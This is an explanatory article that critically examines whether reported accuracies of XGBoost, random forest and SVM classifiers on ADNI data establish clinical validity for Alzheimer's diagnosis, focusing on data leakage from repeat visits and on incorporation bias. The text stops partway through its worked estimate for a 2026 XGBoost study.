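# Whether the accuracy of XGBoost, random forest and SVM on ADNI data shows that a classifier is clinically valid for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease

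## Alzheimer's diagnosis, the ADNI cohort and how a classifier is scored

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the leading cause of dementia in older people. Amyloid-beta protein forms plaques between nerve cells, and tau protein forms tangles inside them. Nerve cells lose their connections and die, the brain shrinks, and memory usually declines first. The protein changes start long before memory declines. Veitch, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of the Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to advancing AD research*, cite a model in which amyloid measurements become abnormal about two decades before the first symptoms.

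For years researchers have tried to automate Alzheimer's diagnosis with classifiers, programs that use a person's data to assign them to a diagnostic group. Much of this work uses data from one research study, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and many of the resulting papers report accuracies of 90% or more. What such a figure means for a patient depends on what it measures and whose diagnoses it includes.

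### Dementia, MCI and the memory clinic

A person has dementia when memory or thinking has declined so far that they can no longer manage daily life alone. Alzheimer's disease, damaged blood vessels, Lewy body disease and frontotemporal degeneration can all cause it, and older people often have more than one of these at once. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia. People with MCI have worse memory than their age explains and are aware of it, but they still live independently. Aisen, Donohue and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*, put the usual rate of progression from MCI to dementia at 10 to 15% a year, with studies ranging from 5 to 20%.

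In ADNI's early years, its researchers used "AD" and "dementia" as synonyms, and the three labels that most classifier papers use still reflect this: CN for cognitively normal, MCI, and AD. A person in the AD group has dementia that a clinician attributed to Alzheimer's disease. Someone in the MCI or even the CN group may have the disease in the brain without dementia.

Memory clinics diagnose patients in steps. *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic* (Klöppel, Peter and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine at the university clinic in Freiburg, Germany. The doctor takes a medical history, asks relatives what they have noticed, and carries out a neurological examination. The patient then takes cognitive tests. The best known is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test with a maximum of 30 points, though Freiburg used a longer battery. Clinicians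 also grade how much the impairment affects everyday life on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). They then use a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan to rule out a tumour, an abscess or a build-up of fluid, and to see where the brain has shrunk. Some patients have blood tests. If the doctors were still unsure, they ordered a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show activity or protein deposits in the brain, or an analysis of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins have since become available, including one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

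A doctor has to determine whether a patient is impaired and, if so, why. A classifier that separates healthy volunteers from people with established dementia mostly helps with the first question, which is the easier one. The patients a clinic spends its time on already have a complaint, and the doctor has to decide among several explanations for it, including that nothing much is wrong.

### What ADNI is for

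ADNI grew out of dozens of drug trials that, by the early 2000s, had failed to slow the disease. Investigators began to suspect that too many nerve cells were already gone by the dementia stage. They wanted to run trials in people with MCI, but they lacked standard methods and good data on how such people decline. According to the *Centralized Review of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories*, talks between Neil Buckholtz of the US National Institute on Aging and William Potter of the drug company Eli Lilly helped lay the foundation for a joint study. ADNI dates its launch to October 2004, though papers that use its data often give 2003. The institute, 13 pharmaceutical companies and two foundations contributed $67 million over six years. Michael Weiner of the University of California, San Francisco, leads the study.

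According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, the study set out to approximate the cohort of a clinical trial, and Aisen and colleagues explain that its measurements were meant to reflect how people on placebo would fare. This is a sensible way to plan drug trials, but it meant excluding people whose dementia probably had another cause, whom memory clinics also have to see.

Staff at more than 60 centres in the United States and Canada collect cognitive tests, clinical ratings, MRI, PET scans (for glucose use, amyloid and tau), spinal fluid, blood, genetic data and, for some participants, brain tissue after death. They see people with MCI every six months for two years and yearly after that, according to *Trajectories and timing of accelerated decline in specific memory domains*. The ADNIGO phase recruited people with milder memory problems than ADNI1 had, ADNI2 filled in the range from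 normal ageing to mild dementia, and ADNI3 added tau scans. ADNI4 began enrolling in 2023, with screening from home, and aims to recruit a more representative group of up to 1,500 people.

ADNI's newest full count is 3,032 people, dated November 2025. It comes from *ADNI-Enrollment* in ADNIMERGE2, a software package of ADNI's data tables.

| Phase | Began | Enrolled | CN | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
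| ADNI1 | 2004 | 819 | 229 | 397 | 193 |
| ADNIGO | 2010 | 131 | 1 | 128 | 0 |
| ADNI2 | 2011 | 790 | 295 | 344 | 151 |
| ADNI3 | 2016 | 696 | 378 | 244 | 74 |
| ADNI4 | 2023 | 596 | 312 | 225 | 59 |
| All | | 3,032 | 1,215 | 1,338 | 477 |

Two ADNIGO participants have no baseline diagnosis in the table. In March 2026, ADNI withdrew all data from 78 participants because it had serious doubts about their cognitive and functional assessments. If the November count included all of them, about 2,950 people remain.

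Few datasets are as good as ADNI for comparing methods. Its centres follow standard scanning protocols, so brain volumes measured in different cities are roughly comparable. *Overview of Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and future clinical trials* (Weiner, Kanoria and colleagues, 2024) describes how ADNI's spinal-fluid analyses helped two manufacturers, Roche and Fujirebio, win FDA approval for diagnostic tests. Drug companies also used ADNI data to design the trials of lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that slow the disease. Follow-up now reaches two decades for some participants, so a researcher can look up what happened to someone who had MCI in 2006, which a hospital's scan archive rarely allows.

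The data are also open to scientists anywhere who apply and accept the terms of use. ADNI's *Informatics* lists 26,588 active accounts, and Veitch and colleagues count more than 7,000 publications, about 1,830 of them from January 2023 to June 2025. ADNI's own investigators wrote only about a tenth of the total. Two teams can run different algorithms on the same people with the same measurements, and any gap in their results then comes from the algorithms, provided both teams select the same people. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, classified 150 ADNI participants, 50 from each diagnostic group. Their results would not be directly comparable with those of a team that included every participant, even though both used ADNI data.

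### From a row of data to a class

All three algorithms learn from a table in which each row describes one person at one visit. One column holds the diagnosis, and the others hold measurements such as age, a test score and the volume of the hippocampus, a memory structure that shrinks early in the disease. Training adjusts the algorithm to reproduce the recorded diagnoses from the measurements as well as it can. The trained algorithm then uses a new patient's measurements to predict a diagnostic class.

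The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the random forest, a collection of decision trees, in 2001. Each tree puts a patient through a series of comparisons, such as whether hippocampal volume or a memory score is below a cut-off, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that carries a class. During training, the algorithm chooses the column and cut-off that best separate the diagnoses at each branching. One deep tree tends to fit the oddities of its training rows. The algorithm therefore grows several hundred trees, each from a random draw of the rows, and considers only a few randomly chosen columns at each branching, so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest gives a new patient the class that most trees predict. If 430 of 500 trees predict dementia, the class is dementia and the usual probability estimate is about 0.86.

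XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin described in 2016, also uses trees but grows them one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With two classes, every training row has a current probability p of dementia and a true label y, which is 1 for dementia and 0 otherwise. The next tree groups rows with similar errors and gives each leaf the value −Σ(p − y) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ), where λ is a penalty that keeps the corrections small. If a leaf holds ten people, eight of them with dementia, all at p = 0.5, then Σ(p − y) is 5 − 8 = −3 and Σp(1 − p) is 2.5. With λ = 1, the leaf's value is 3/3.5, or 0.86. XGBoost multiplies this value by a fraction, 0.3 by default, and adds the result to each person's score, which raises the probability for those ten from 50% to 56%. The full model contains hundreds of such trees, and a new patient's score is the sum of the scaled leaf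 values that their row reaches, converted to a probability.

A support vector machine (SVM), in the form that Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1995, treats each row as a point in a space with one dimension per column and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Because the classes overlap in real patients, the algorithm allows some points on the wrong side, with a penalty that the user sets. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the points on the edge of the gap, inside it or on its wrong side. A kernel function allows the boundary to curve. The SVM classifies a new patient by the side of the boundary they fall on, and with three classes the usual method is to build a boundary for each pair and take a vote. The columns need a common scale first, because otherwise a volume in thousands of cubic millimetres would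 outweigh a test scored out of 30. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost do not need this scaling, so skipping it can make an SVM less accurate without affecting XGBoost.

The algorithms are trained on diagnosis labels, and scoring treats the same kind of label as the truth, regardless of how the diagnoses were made. The labels treated as the truth are called the reference standard. In ADNI, the reference standard is a clinician's judgement based partly on cut-offs in the cognitive tests.

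### Reading the score

Suppose a team tests a classifier on 200 people, 40 of whom have dementia according to the reference standard. A confusion matrix compares the classifier's output with the reference diagnosis.

| | Classifier: dementia | Classifier: no dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No dementia | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of classifications that are correct, here (30 + 152)/200, or 91%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly identifies as having it, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly identifies as not having it, here 152 of 160, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct in each class. With two classes, that is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%.

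The gap between 91% and 85% comes from the proportions of people with and without dementia. A program that answered "no dementia" for everybody would score 80% on this table, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, and would miss everyone who has it. In ADNI, only 16% of the participants with a baseline diagnosis had dementia, so the same program would reach 84% accuracy at separating dementia from everything else. With all three groups as separate classes, always answering "MCI" would score 44%. An accuracy of 90% is therefore a small gain over always giving the most common answer in the first task and a large gain in the second, and the reader needs the number of people in each class to tell which applies.

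Most classifiers produce a score and turn it into a class using a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the rate of cases caught against the rate of false alarms across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The example contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.93 would mean that the person with dementia has the higher score in 5,952 of them. The AUC depends heavily on which groups are compared. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of AI methods by Wu and colleagues with a pooled AUC of 0.95 for AD against CN, but 0.80 for AD against MCI and 0.83 for MCI against CN.

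Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match what actually happens. If a classifier gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of dementia, about 70 should have it. Suppose the program in the example gave a probability of 95% to each of the 38 people it labelled with dementia. Only 30 of them (79%) have it, so the program was badly overconfident about this group. That 79% is the positive predictive value, which changes with how common dementia is among the people tested.

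A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues apply to brain images. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed − predicted|

For the example, that gives 0.19 × 0.16 + 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.04. This looks harmless because the many easy negatives dilute the 16-point error among the positives. Accuracy and AUC are unaffected by the error, and both would stay the same if every 95% were replaced with 60%.

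### Kinds of validity, kinds of validation

A classifier can score well on a dataset without being a good medical test. The terms for this difference come from genetic testing. In the early 2000s, James Haddow and Glenn Palomaki developed a scheme for evaluating new tests, in a project funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The scheme is called ACCE, for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. People now use the first three terms for diagnostic tests of all kinds.

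Analytical validity concerns the measurement itself. If a classifier relies on hippocampal volume, two scans of the same person in the same week should produce nearly the same volume and the same class. Clinical validity is whether the result identifies the condition in the patients for whom the test is meant, which is usually judged by sensitivity and specificity among those patients. Clinical utility is whether patients do better because a doctor used the test. A test can have high clinical validity and no utility, for instance when it repeats what the doctor already knew from a short examination.

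A particular test is clinically valid only for a stated intended use, which specifies the patients, the setting and the decision. In May 2026, ADNI warned users of its data not to apply the cut-offs from the blood test mentioned earlier, which the regulator had already cleared, to the study's own blood results. Those results came from research versions of the same manufacturer's assays, and the cut-offs hold only for the cleared test system and its intended population. ADNI wrote that using them on research samples may misclassify people, and that the outcome "does not represent the clinical performance characteristics" of the cleared test.

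Researchers gather evidence of a classifier's clinical validity in three main ways. In internal validation, they hold back part of the data, often a fifth, train on the rest and score the part held back. Cross-validation repeats this until every part has been scored. The people held back come from the same centres as the training group and entered under the same rules. Because ADNI participants appear at many visits, all of a person's visits must fall on the same side of the split. In external validation, researchers test the finished model on data from another source, with other scanners and other patients. In prospective validation, they enrol patients as they arrive and run the classifier on them under a plan fixed in advance. A study can be both external and prospective. Klöppel and colleagues, for example, screened 1,303 referrals to the Freiburg clinic between June 2011 and June 2014,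 and none of their training scans came from the scanner they used for the test. They wrote that earlier studies had, with few exceptions, reported cross-validation results or taken training and test data from the same source.

A typical ADNI study trains a classifier on most of the ADNI data and counts the correct labels it assigns to the rest. Which kinds of validity and validation does the resulting accuracy address?

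## The 2024 study that reported 91% for XGBoost, 90% for random forest and 75% for SVM

In *Intelligent Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Based on Machine Learning* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues at the China University of Petroleum trained all three algorithms on ADNI data. XGBoost reached an accuracy of 91%, the random forest 90% and the SVM 75%. They concluded that XGBoost was the best diagnostic method of the three and that their study offers "strong support for the clinical diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease". They describe most of the steps between ADNI's table and this conclusion, but the ones they leave out are important.

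### From ADNI's table to nine columns

Li and colleagues used ADNI's finer division into five groups. It separates people with subjective memory complaints (SMC), who worry about their memory but score normally on tests, from other cognitively normal (CN) participants. It also divides MCI into early (EMCI) and late (LMCI) by how much of a short story a person recalls after a delay. The paper lists 4,850 CN, 1,416 SMC, 2,968 EMCI, 5,236 LMCI and 1,738 AD.

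ADNI's table has many gaps because few participants have every scan and test at every visit. Li and colleagues deleted the columns with the most gaps. For each remaining incomplete column, they trained a random forest on the complete columns and used its predictions to fill the gaps. They do not state whether the diagnosis was one of those complete columns. If it was, every filled value would contain some information about the diagnosis. They also describe filling gaps across the whole table, which would mean that rows later used for testing helped determine values in the training rows. XGBoost did not need this step because it can handle missing values itself. Li and colleagues write that they overcame the problem of missing data, but they do not report accuracy without the filled values.

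Li and colleagues counted a value as an outlier if it lay more than 1.5 interquartile ranges (the distance between the first and third quartiles) below the first quartile or above the third, and they replaced it with the column's median. This can be reasonable for typing errors, but in a table where most people have mild problems or none, the extreme test scores belong to the sickest participants. For example, if the quartiles of CDR-SB (the sum of the six part-scores of the Clinical Dementia Rating, which runs from 0 to 18) were 0 and 2.5 and its median were 1, the upper limit would be 2.5 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A person with a score of 9, who plainly has dementia, would then receive a score of 1, which would fit MCI. Li and colleagues do not report how many values they changed, but this step may well have lowered the classifiers' accuracy.

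They also removed race and ethnicity, because nearly all rows had the same value. They then numbered the five groups from 1 (CN) to 5 (AD) and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each column and the group number. Three columns had a coefficient above 0.45 in absolute value: CDR-SB, a questionnaire on everyday activities (FAQ) and a delayed word-recall item (ADASQ4). Age, sex, whole-brain volume and intracranial volume were all below 0.1.

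The final models used nine columns. Five were cognitive or functional scores: the three above, the MMSE and an 11-item cognitive scale (ADAS11). The other four were listed as MRI measurements: whole-brain volume, ventricle volume, intracranial volume and a column called IMAGEUID. Two of these had shown almost no correlation with the diagnosis. The models did not use hippocampal volume.

Li and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this ten times for the two tree-based models. The random forest correctly classified about 98% of training rows and 90% of test rows, XGBoost 96% and 91%, and the SVM about 75% of both. Always answering "LMCI" would score 32%, so 91% over five classes looks like a very large gain. However, they report only accuracy, and without a confusion matrix, readers can't tell how many of the people with dementia the models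 missed.

### Visits listed as people

The five counts add up to 16,208, and Li and colleagues call them individuals. (Elsewhere they give a total of 16,222 and do not explain the difference.) ADNI has never had nearly that many participants. The next table compares their counts with ADNI's own enrolment up to November 2025, excluding two participants with no baseline diagnosis.

| Group at enrolment | Rows in Li and colleagues | People enrolled by ADNI | Rows per person |
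|---|---|---|---|
| CN, including SMC | 6,266 | 1,215 | 5.2 |
| MCI, early and late | 8,204 | 1,338 | 6.1 |
| AD | 1,738 | 477 | 3.6 |
| All | 16,208 | 3,030 | 5.3 |

The rows in the 2024 study's dataset are almost certainly visits. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues, 2026) used an ADNI dataset of nearly the same size, with 16,421 visits from 2,430 people, an average of 6.8 visits each.

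With repeat visits, a random split of the rows puts the same people in the training set and the test set. Suppose a person has k visits, and each has a 70% chance of going to training. A visit in the test set then has k − 1 sibling visits, and the chance that all of them are in the test set too is 0.3^(k−1). The chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is therefore

1 − 0.3^(k−1)

If 70% of visits are randomly assigned to training, the chance that a test visit has at least one other visit from the same person in the training set is 70% for someone with two visits, 91% with three and 97% with four. With seven visits, roughly the average in Otapo and colleagues' dataset, the chance is over 99.9%, and on average about four of the person's other six visits will be in training.

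This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data or the inputs contain information that would not be available for a new patient. Intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, hardly changes in an adult, and the volumes of the brain and ventricles change slowly, so together they nearly identify a person. A classifier can then score well by matching a test row to the same person's other visits and repeating the diagnosis from those visits. *Deep Learning in Alzheimer's disease* (2019), a review of image-based methods, describes how, once a patient's brain is in both the training and test sets, its individual shape influences the decision more than the signs of dementia do. The review excluded any study that did not explicitly describe how it prevented leakage, so it would have excluded the paper by Li and colleagues.

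Decision trees are well suited to this kind of matching because they can isolate a small region of the data that holds one person's visits. An SVM with a smooth boundary is much less suited to it. This difference could explain the gap between 91% and 75%, but so could the type of SVM used. Li and colleagues give the equation of a flat boundary and do not name a kernel, so their SVM may have been too rigid to separate five overlapping groups.

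The ten repetitions do not show whether the same person's rows were in both the training and test sets, because a test set of about 4,860 rows would give a stable accuracy either way. The random forest's drop from 98% to 90% would normally be a rough guide to overfitting, but if the two sets shared people, the drop for a new person would be larger.

Li and colleagues do not report splitting the data by person. ADNI's participant code was among the columns they initially kept, so they could have done so without mentioning it. Leakage is therefore likely but not proven. Anyone with access to ADNI could test for it by keeping each person's visits on the same side of the split and rerunning the models.

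### An image number and a diagnosis that never changes

IMAGEUID is the number that the image archive gives to a scan. It measures nothing about the brain, and a doctor could not use it, but it may have helped the classifier. Archive numbers generally rise as scans arrive, so a low number suggests an early scan, and ADNI did not recruit its early-MCI and memory-complaint groups in its first phase. A tree could learn that scans below a certain number never belong to either group. This rule would raise the accuracy on ADNI but would be meaningless in a hospital. Where a visit had no scan number, the filling step would have inserted an artificial one.

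The choice of target makes the problem worse, because the models had to predict DX_bl, the diagnosis at enrolment, which ADNI's table repeats in every later row for the same person. Many of those people got worse after they enrolled. *Predicting the progression of mild cognitive impairment using machine learning* (Ansart, Epelbaum and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 71.6% of ADNI's participants with MCI were still stable two years after they joined. Suppose a woman enrolled with late MCI and has now had dementia for three years. If the classifier uses her current test scores and answers "AD", it counts as wrong, but if it matches her to her earlier visits and answers "LMCI", it counts as right. Because the enrolment diagnosis is the same in all her rows, a program that only found another visit by the same person and copied its label would be right every time.

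It is also doubtful that the clinical information in the nine columns could yield 91% by itself. The memory-complaint group (SMC) differs from the other cognitively normal participants (CN) mainly in being worried, and none of the columns records worry. A classifier that labelled every SMC row as CN and made no other mistake would score 14,792 out of 16,208, or 91.3%. To reach the reported figure, it would need to be nearly perfect on everything else, including the line between early and late MCI, which ADNI draws with a story-recall test that is also missing from the columns. The columns may separate the groups indirectly, but the models more likely used the person's identity or the scan number.

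### How far a split can move a score

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that applied these networks, which learn patterns directly from images, to brain MRI. They found clear data leakage in six and could not rule it out in ten more. Some studies put images of the same person in both the training and test data. Others selected inputs or generated extra training images before splitting the data, or had no separate test set.

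The studies chose participants in different ways, but their scores suggest that leakage inflated some of the results. For separating AD from CN, the studies without detected leakage scored between 76% and 91%, and every score above 91% came from an experiment with clear or suspected leakage. For the three-class task of CN, MCI and AD, the only study without detected leakage reached 57%, while the four others reached 80% to 97%.

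Wen and colleagues also measured the effect on ADNI. They trained a network to separate AD from CN using two-dimensional slices of MRI scans. Its balanced accuracy was 0.79 when each person's slices were kept together and 1.00 when slices were assigned at random. This is an extreme case because slices from one scan are nearly copies of each other. A 2018 experiment by Bäckström and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues cite, is closer to the situation in Li and colleagues' data. It used scans of the same people at different times, and splitting by image instead of by person raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

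Papers from 2026 have repeated the comparison on other data. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, used slices from OASIS-1, a public MRI collection unrelated to ADNI. Their network correctly classified 99.19% of test slices under a random split and 79.25% when they kept each person's slices on the same side of the split. Since 285 of the 366 people in that dataset (78%) had no dementia, the second result is barely better than always answering "no dementia".

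Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues (2026), in *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, reviewed 46 studies of the same EEG recordings from 88 people, again not from ADNI. They graded each study by how carefully it had kept the people in its training and test data separate and chosen its settings. The average accuracy for distinguishing AD from CN was 90.81% across all studies and 82.11% across those in the strictest grade. In studies with sound validation, traditional algorithms did about as well as deep networks.

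Unlike these experiments, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) used tables of measurements, as Li and colleagues did, though its patients had Parkinson's disease. On repeat voice recordings, splitting by recording instead of by person raised the AUC by 0.11 to 0.20. In a second dataset, which tracked how severe the disease was, a model that had seemed modestly useful did no better for new patients than guessing the average. Replacing a linear model with a random forest did not help. The paper recommends treating accuracies from splits by record as upper bounds, and it is sensible to read the 91% the same way. It is hard to say how far below 91% the true figure lies. Visits six months apart differ more than slices do, so a loss nearer to Bäckström's 8 points than to Sifat's 20 seems plausible, but the enrolment target and the image number could make it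 larger.

A high score can also be a sign of flawed methods. Ansart and colleagues reviewed 172 articles that predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia. This is a different task from diagnosing someone today, but 84.6% of the articles used ADNI. The review found methodological problems in 18.5% of the experiments with an AUC below 0.75, and in 36.4% of those at or above it. In 26.5% of the articles, the researchers had used the test data in training, for instance to choose the inputs. Li and colleagues appear to have done the same when they calculated their correlations on the full table, although with so few columns and so many rows this probably changed little.

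The same review found that the type of algorithm had no significant effect on the AUC across 120 experiments without identified problems. In a further analysis, linear models did worse, but mainly when they had no imaging data. Wen and colleagues found that an SVM trained on MRI reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 for AD against CN on ADNI, as good as their best networks. XGBoost may still have a real advantage on Li and colleagues' data, but a gap of about 15 points between standard algorithms on the same data is unusual enough to suggest a problem with the set-up.

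### ADNI results with each person on one side

Several ADNI papers from 2026 avoid the problem. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) did so in two simple steps. It used 4,275 ADNI samples to classify CN against AD, many of them repeat measurements, and assigned all of a person's samples to the same part of the data, for training, tuning or testing. It then calculated the scaling of each column on the training part and applied it unchanged to the other two.

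Tanzi, Lian and Cavinato (2026), in *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, tested the harder task of telling CN, MCI and AD apart. They used MRI and tau PET scans from 881 ADNI participants, along with blood results for most of them, and excluded cognitive scores. Their combined model had an accuracy of 70.3% and a balanced accuracy of 66.0%. Always answering "CN" would have been 58% accurate, since 512 of the 881 were cognitively normal. The model correctly classified 429 of those 512 and 67 of the 97 people with AD, but only 123 of the 272 with MCI. It misclassified 116 of the other people with MCI as cognitively normal. More elaborate ways of combining the scans and blood results did not help, and the authors concluded that the measurements contain too little information about MCI.

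Otapo and colleagues left out the MCI visits and classified ADNI participants only as cognitively normal or having dementia, which is much easier than also identifying MCI. They kept all of a person's visits in one fold, filled in missing values only from earlier visits, and excluded all cognitive and functional scores from the diagnostic inputs. Their neural network still had an AUC of 0.947 on ADNI. When they pooled ADNI with two smaller cohorts, a simpler combination of logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, the model family that includes XGBoost, did at least as well as the neural network (0.948 against 0.936). So tree-based models perform well on this kind of tabular data without leakage, at least for the easier comparison.

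A result from Islam, Sumayya and colleagues (2026) complicates the case against Li and colleagues. In *Neuro-Duo-MIL*, they used one visit for each of 842 participants in ADNI's first phase and split the data by person, so repeat visits could not leak. Their model was right on 120 of 127 test participants, or 94.49%, over three classes. With so few test participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 89% to 97%, still far above the 70% of Tanzi and colleagues. The obvious difference is that Islam and colleagues gave their model CDR-SB, the MMSE and several memory tests. As *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) notes, cognitive scores are part of ADNI's diagnostic criteria.

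| Study | Data | Task | Split | Cognitive scores as inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ADNI, 16,208 rows | Five groups | By person not reported | Yes | 91% accuracy |
| Islam and colleagues | ADNI, 842 people | CN, MCI, AD | By person | Yes | 94.5% accuracy |
| Tanzi and colleagues | ADNI, 881 people | CN, MCI, AD | By person | No | 70.3% accuracy |
| Otapo and colleagues | ADNI, 2,430 people | CN, dementia | By person | No | AUC 0.947 |
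| Wen and colleagues | ADNI, MRI slices | CN, AD | By slice / by person | No | Balanced accuracy 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Sifat and colleagues | OASIS-1, MRI slices | Stages of dementia | By slice / by person | No | 99.2% / 79.3% accuracy |

A model can therefore exceed 90% accuracy on ADNI without matching people to their earlier visits, if it is given the scores that clinicians use. Li and colleagues gave their models five such scores. With a proper split, their accuracy for the usual three groups might stay high, and repeat visits would then explain only part of the 91%.

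Li and colleagues show that nine columns of ADNI's table contain enough information to identify the group in which a participant enrolled, when that participant's other visits are probably in the training data. XGBoost and the random forest identify it correctly more often than their SVM does. ADNI already records the enrolment group of anyone with earlier visits. The study doesn't measure how often any of the three models would be right about a new patient, who has no earlier visits to match and no ADNI image number. To measure that, a rerun would need to split the data by person, drop the image number and use the diagnosis made at each visit. Even then, the models' inputs would include results from the same examination that produced the diagnosis.

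## A 2026 XGBoost model given the scores that define the diagnosis

*Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease Using Explainable Machine Learning on Clinical Biomarkers* (Hashmi, 2026) trained XGBoost on one ADNI visit per person, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data. The model correctly classified 94.3% of test participants as CN, MCI or AD. But its inputs included the CDR and the MMSE, which ADNI's clinicians use to decide which group a person belongs to.

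### Eight inputs and 247 test participants

Hashmi used first-visit data from 1,641 participants: 608 CN, 767 with MCI and 266 with AD. The model's eight inputs were age, sex, years of education, the MMSE, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA, another 30-point test), the FAQ questionnaire on everyday activities, and two CDR scores, the global CDR and the CDR-SB. It had no scans, blood results or genetic data. To produce a CDR, a trained rater interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The global CDR combines these ratings into one stage: 0 (no impairment), 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. The CDR-SB is the sum of the six ratings.

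Hashmi set aside a random 15% of the participants, 247 people, as the test set, tuned the model on another 15% and trained it on the rest. MoCA scores were missing for 59% of participants, and Hashmi was careful to fill the gaps with a median calculated from the training data alone. Hashmi also balanced the three groups by adding artificial patients, made by interpolating between real ones, to the training data only.

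The final model correctly classified 233 of the 247 people in the test set. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, and its AUC, averaged over the three groups, was 0.982. Given the size of the test set, the true accuracy for ADNI participants is probably between 91% and 97%. Cross-validation on the other 1,394 people gave 94.4%. Always answering "MCI" would score 47%, so the model reproduces ADNI's labels well.

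### How ADNI assigns people to groups

The study's first protocol, ADNI (2005), set cut-offs on the CDR, the MMSE and a story-recall test for entry into each group. The story-recall score is the number of details, out of 25, that a participant remembers after half an hour. The protocol for the ADNI3 phase, ADNI (2016), kept the CDR rules and changed some of the other cut-offs.

| Entry criterion | CN | MCI | AD |
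|---|---|---|---|
| Global CDR, both protocols | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| MMSE, 2005 | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–26 |
| MMSE, 2016 | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–24 |
| Story recall, 16+ years of education, 2005 | 9 or more | 8 or less | 8 or less |
| Story recall, 16+ years of education, 2016 | 9 or more | 10 or less | 8 or less |
| Story recall, 8–15 years of education, 2005 | 5 or more | 4 or less | 4 or less |
| Story recall, 8–15 years of education, 2016 | 5 or more | 9 or less | 4 or less |

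The 2016 story-recall limits for CN and MCI overlap, which gives the CDR even more weight. For example, a man with 12 years of education who worries about his memory could remember seven details of the story, score 28 on the MMSE and meet the test limits for both groups. He can enter as CN if his global CDR is 0 and as MCI if it is 0.5.

Besides meeting the cut-offs, people in the AD group had to meet the published clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease, and a physician had to agree that people in the MCI group did not have dementia. Under the 2005 protocol, a nurse or physician interviews the participant and a study partner and completes the CDR without looking at the other test results. A second member of staff gives the MMSE and the memory tests. An experienced neurologist or psychiatrist then reviews all of it, including the global CDR, its six part-scores and the MMSE, and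 makes the diagnosis. This doctor may also have rated the CDR. A central committee checks the diagnosis.

ADNI also adjusted its entry rules so that the three groups "do not overlap". Under the 2005 rules, someone with a CDR of 0.5 and normal story recall fit none of the groups. Such people come to memory clinics, but the model had few or none to classify.

### Incorporation bias

Suppose doctors define fever as a temperature above 38 °C, and a model receives each patient's temperature. The model will identify fever almost perfectly, but this does not show whether it can detect the infection causing the fever. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this incorporation bias. It arises when all or part of the test being evaluated was also used to make the reference diagnosis. The test and the diagnosis then agree partly because they share information, which makes the measured accuracy too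 high.

In Hashmi's data, the model's inputs overlap heavily with the information used for diagnosis. ADNI's rules set numerical limits for the global CDR and the MMSE, and the diagnosing doctor also had the activities questionnaire and the scores for each part of the CDR. Holding back test participants does not remove this overlap, because doctors diagnosed them in the same way as the training participants. More data would not remove it either.

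Hashmi's group averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the 94.3% a person could reach by applying the CDR by hand. The simplest rule would label a global CDR of 0 as CN, 0.5 as MCI, and 1 or more as AD. The CN group has an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.0, so the rule would be right about practically all 608 people in it. The MCI group has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Anyone in it with a score of 0 or 1 is 0.5 away from the average, so if a share *f* of the group has such scores, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √*f*. A standard deviation of 0.1 makes *f* 4%, so the rule would be right about the other 96%, or 736 people.

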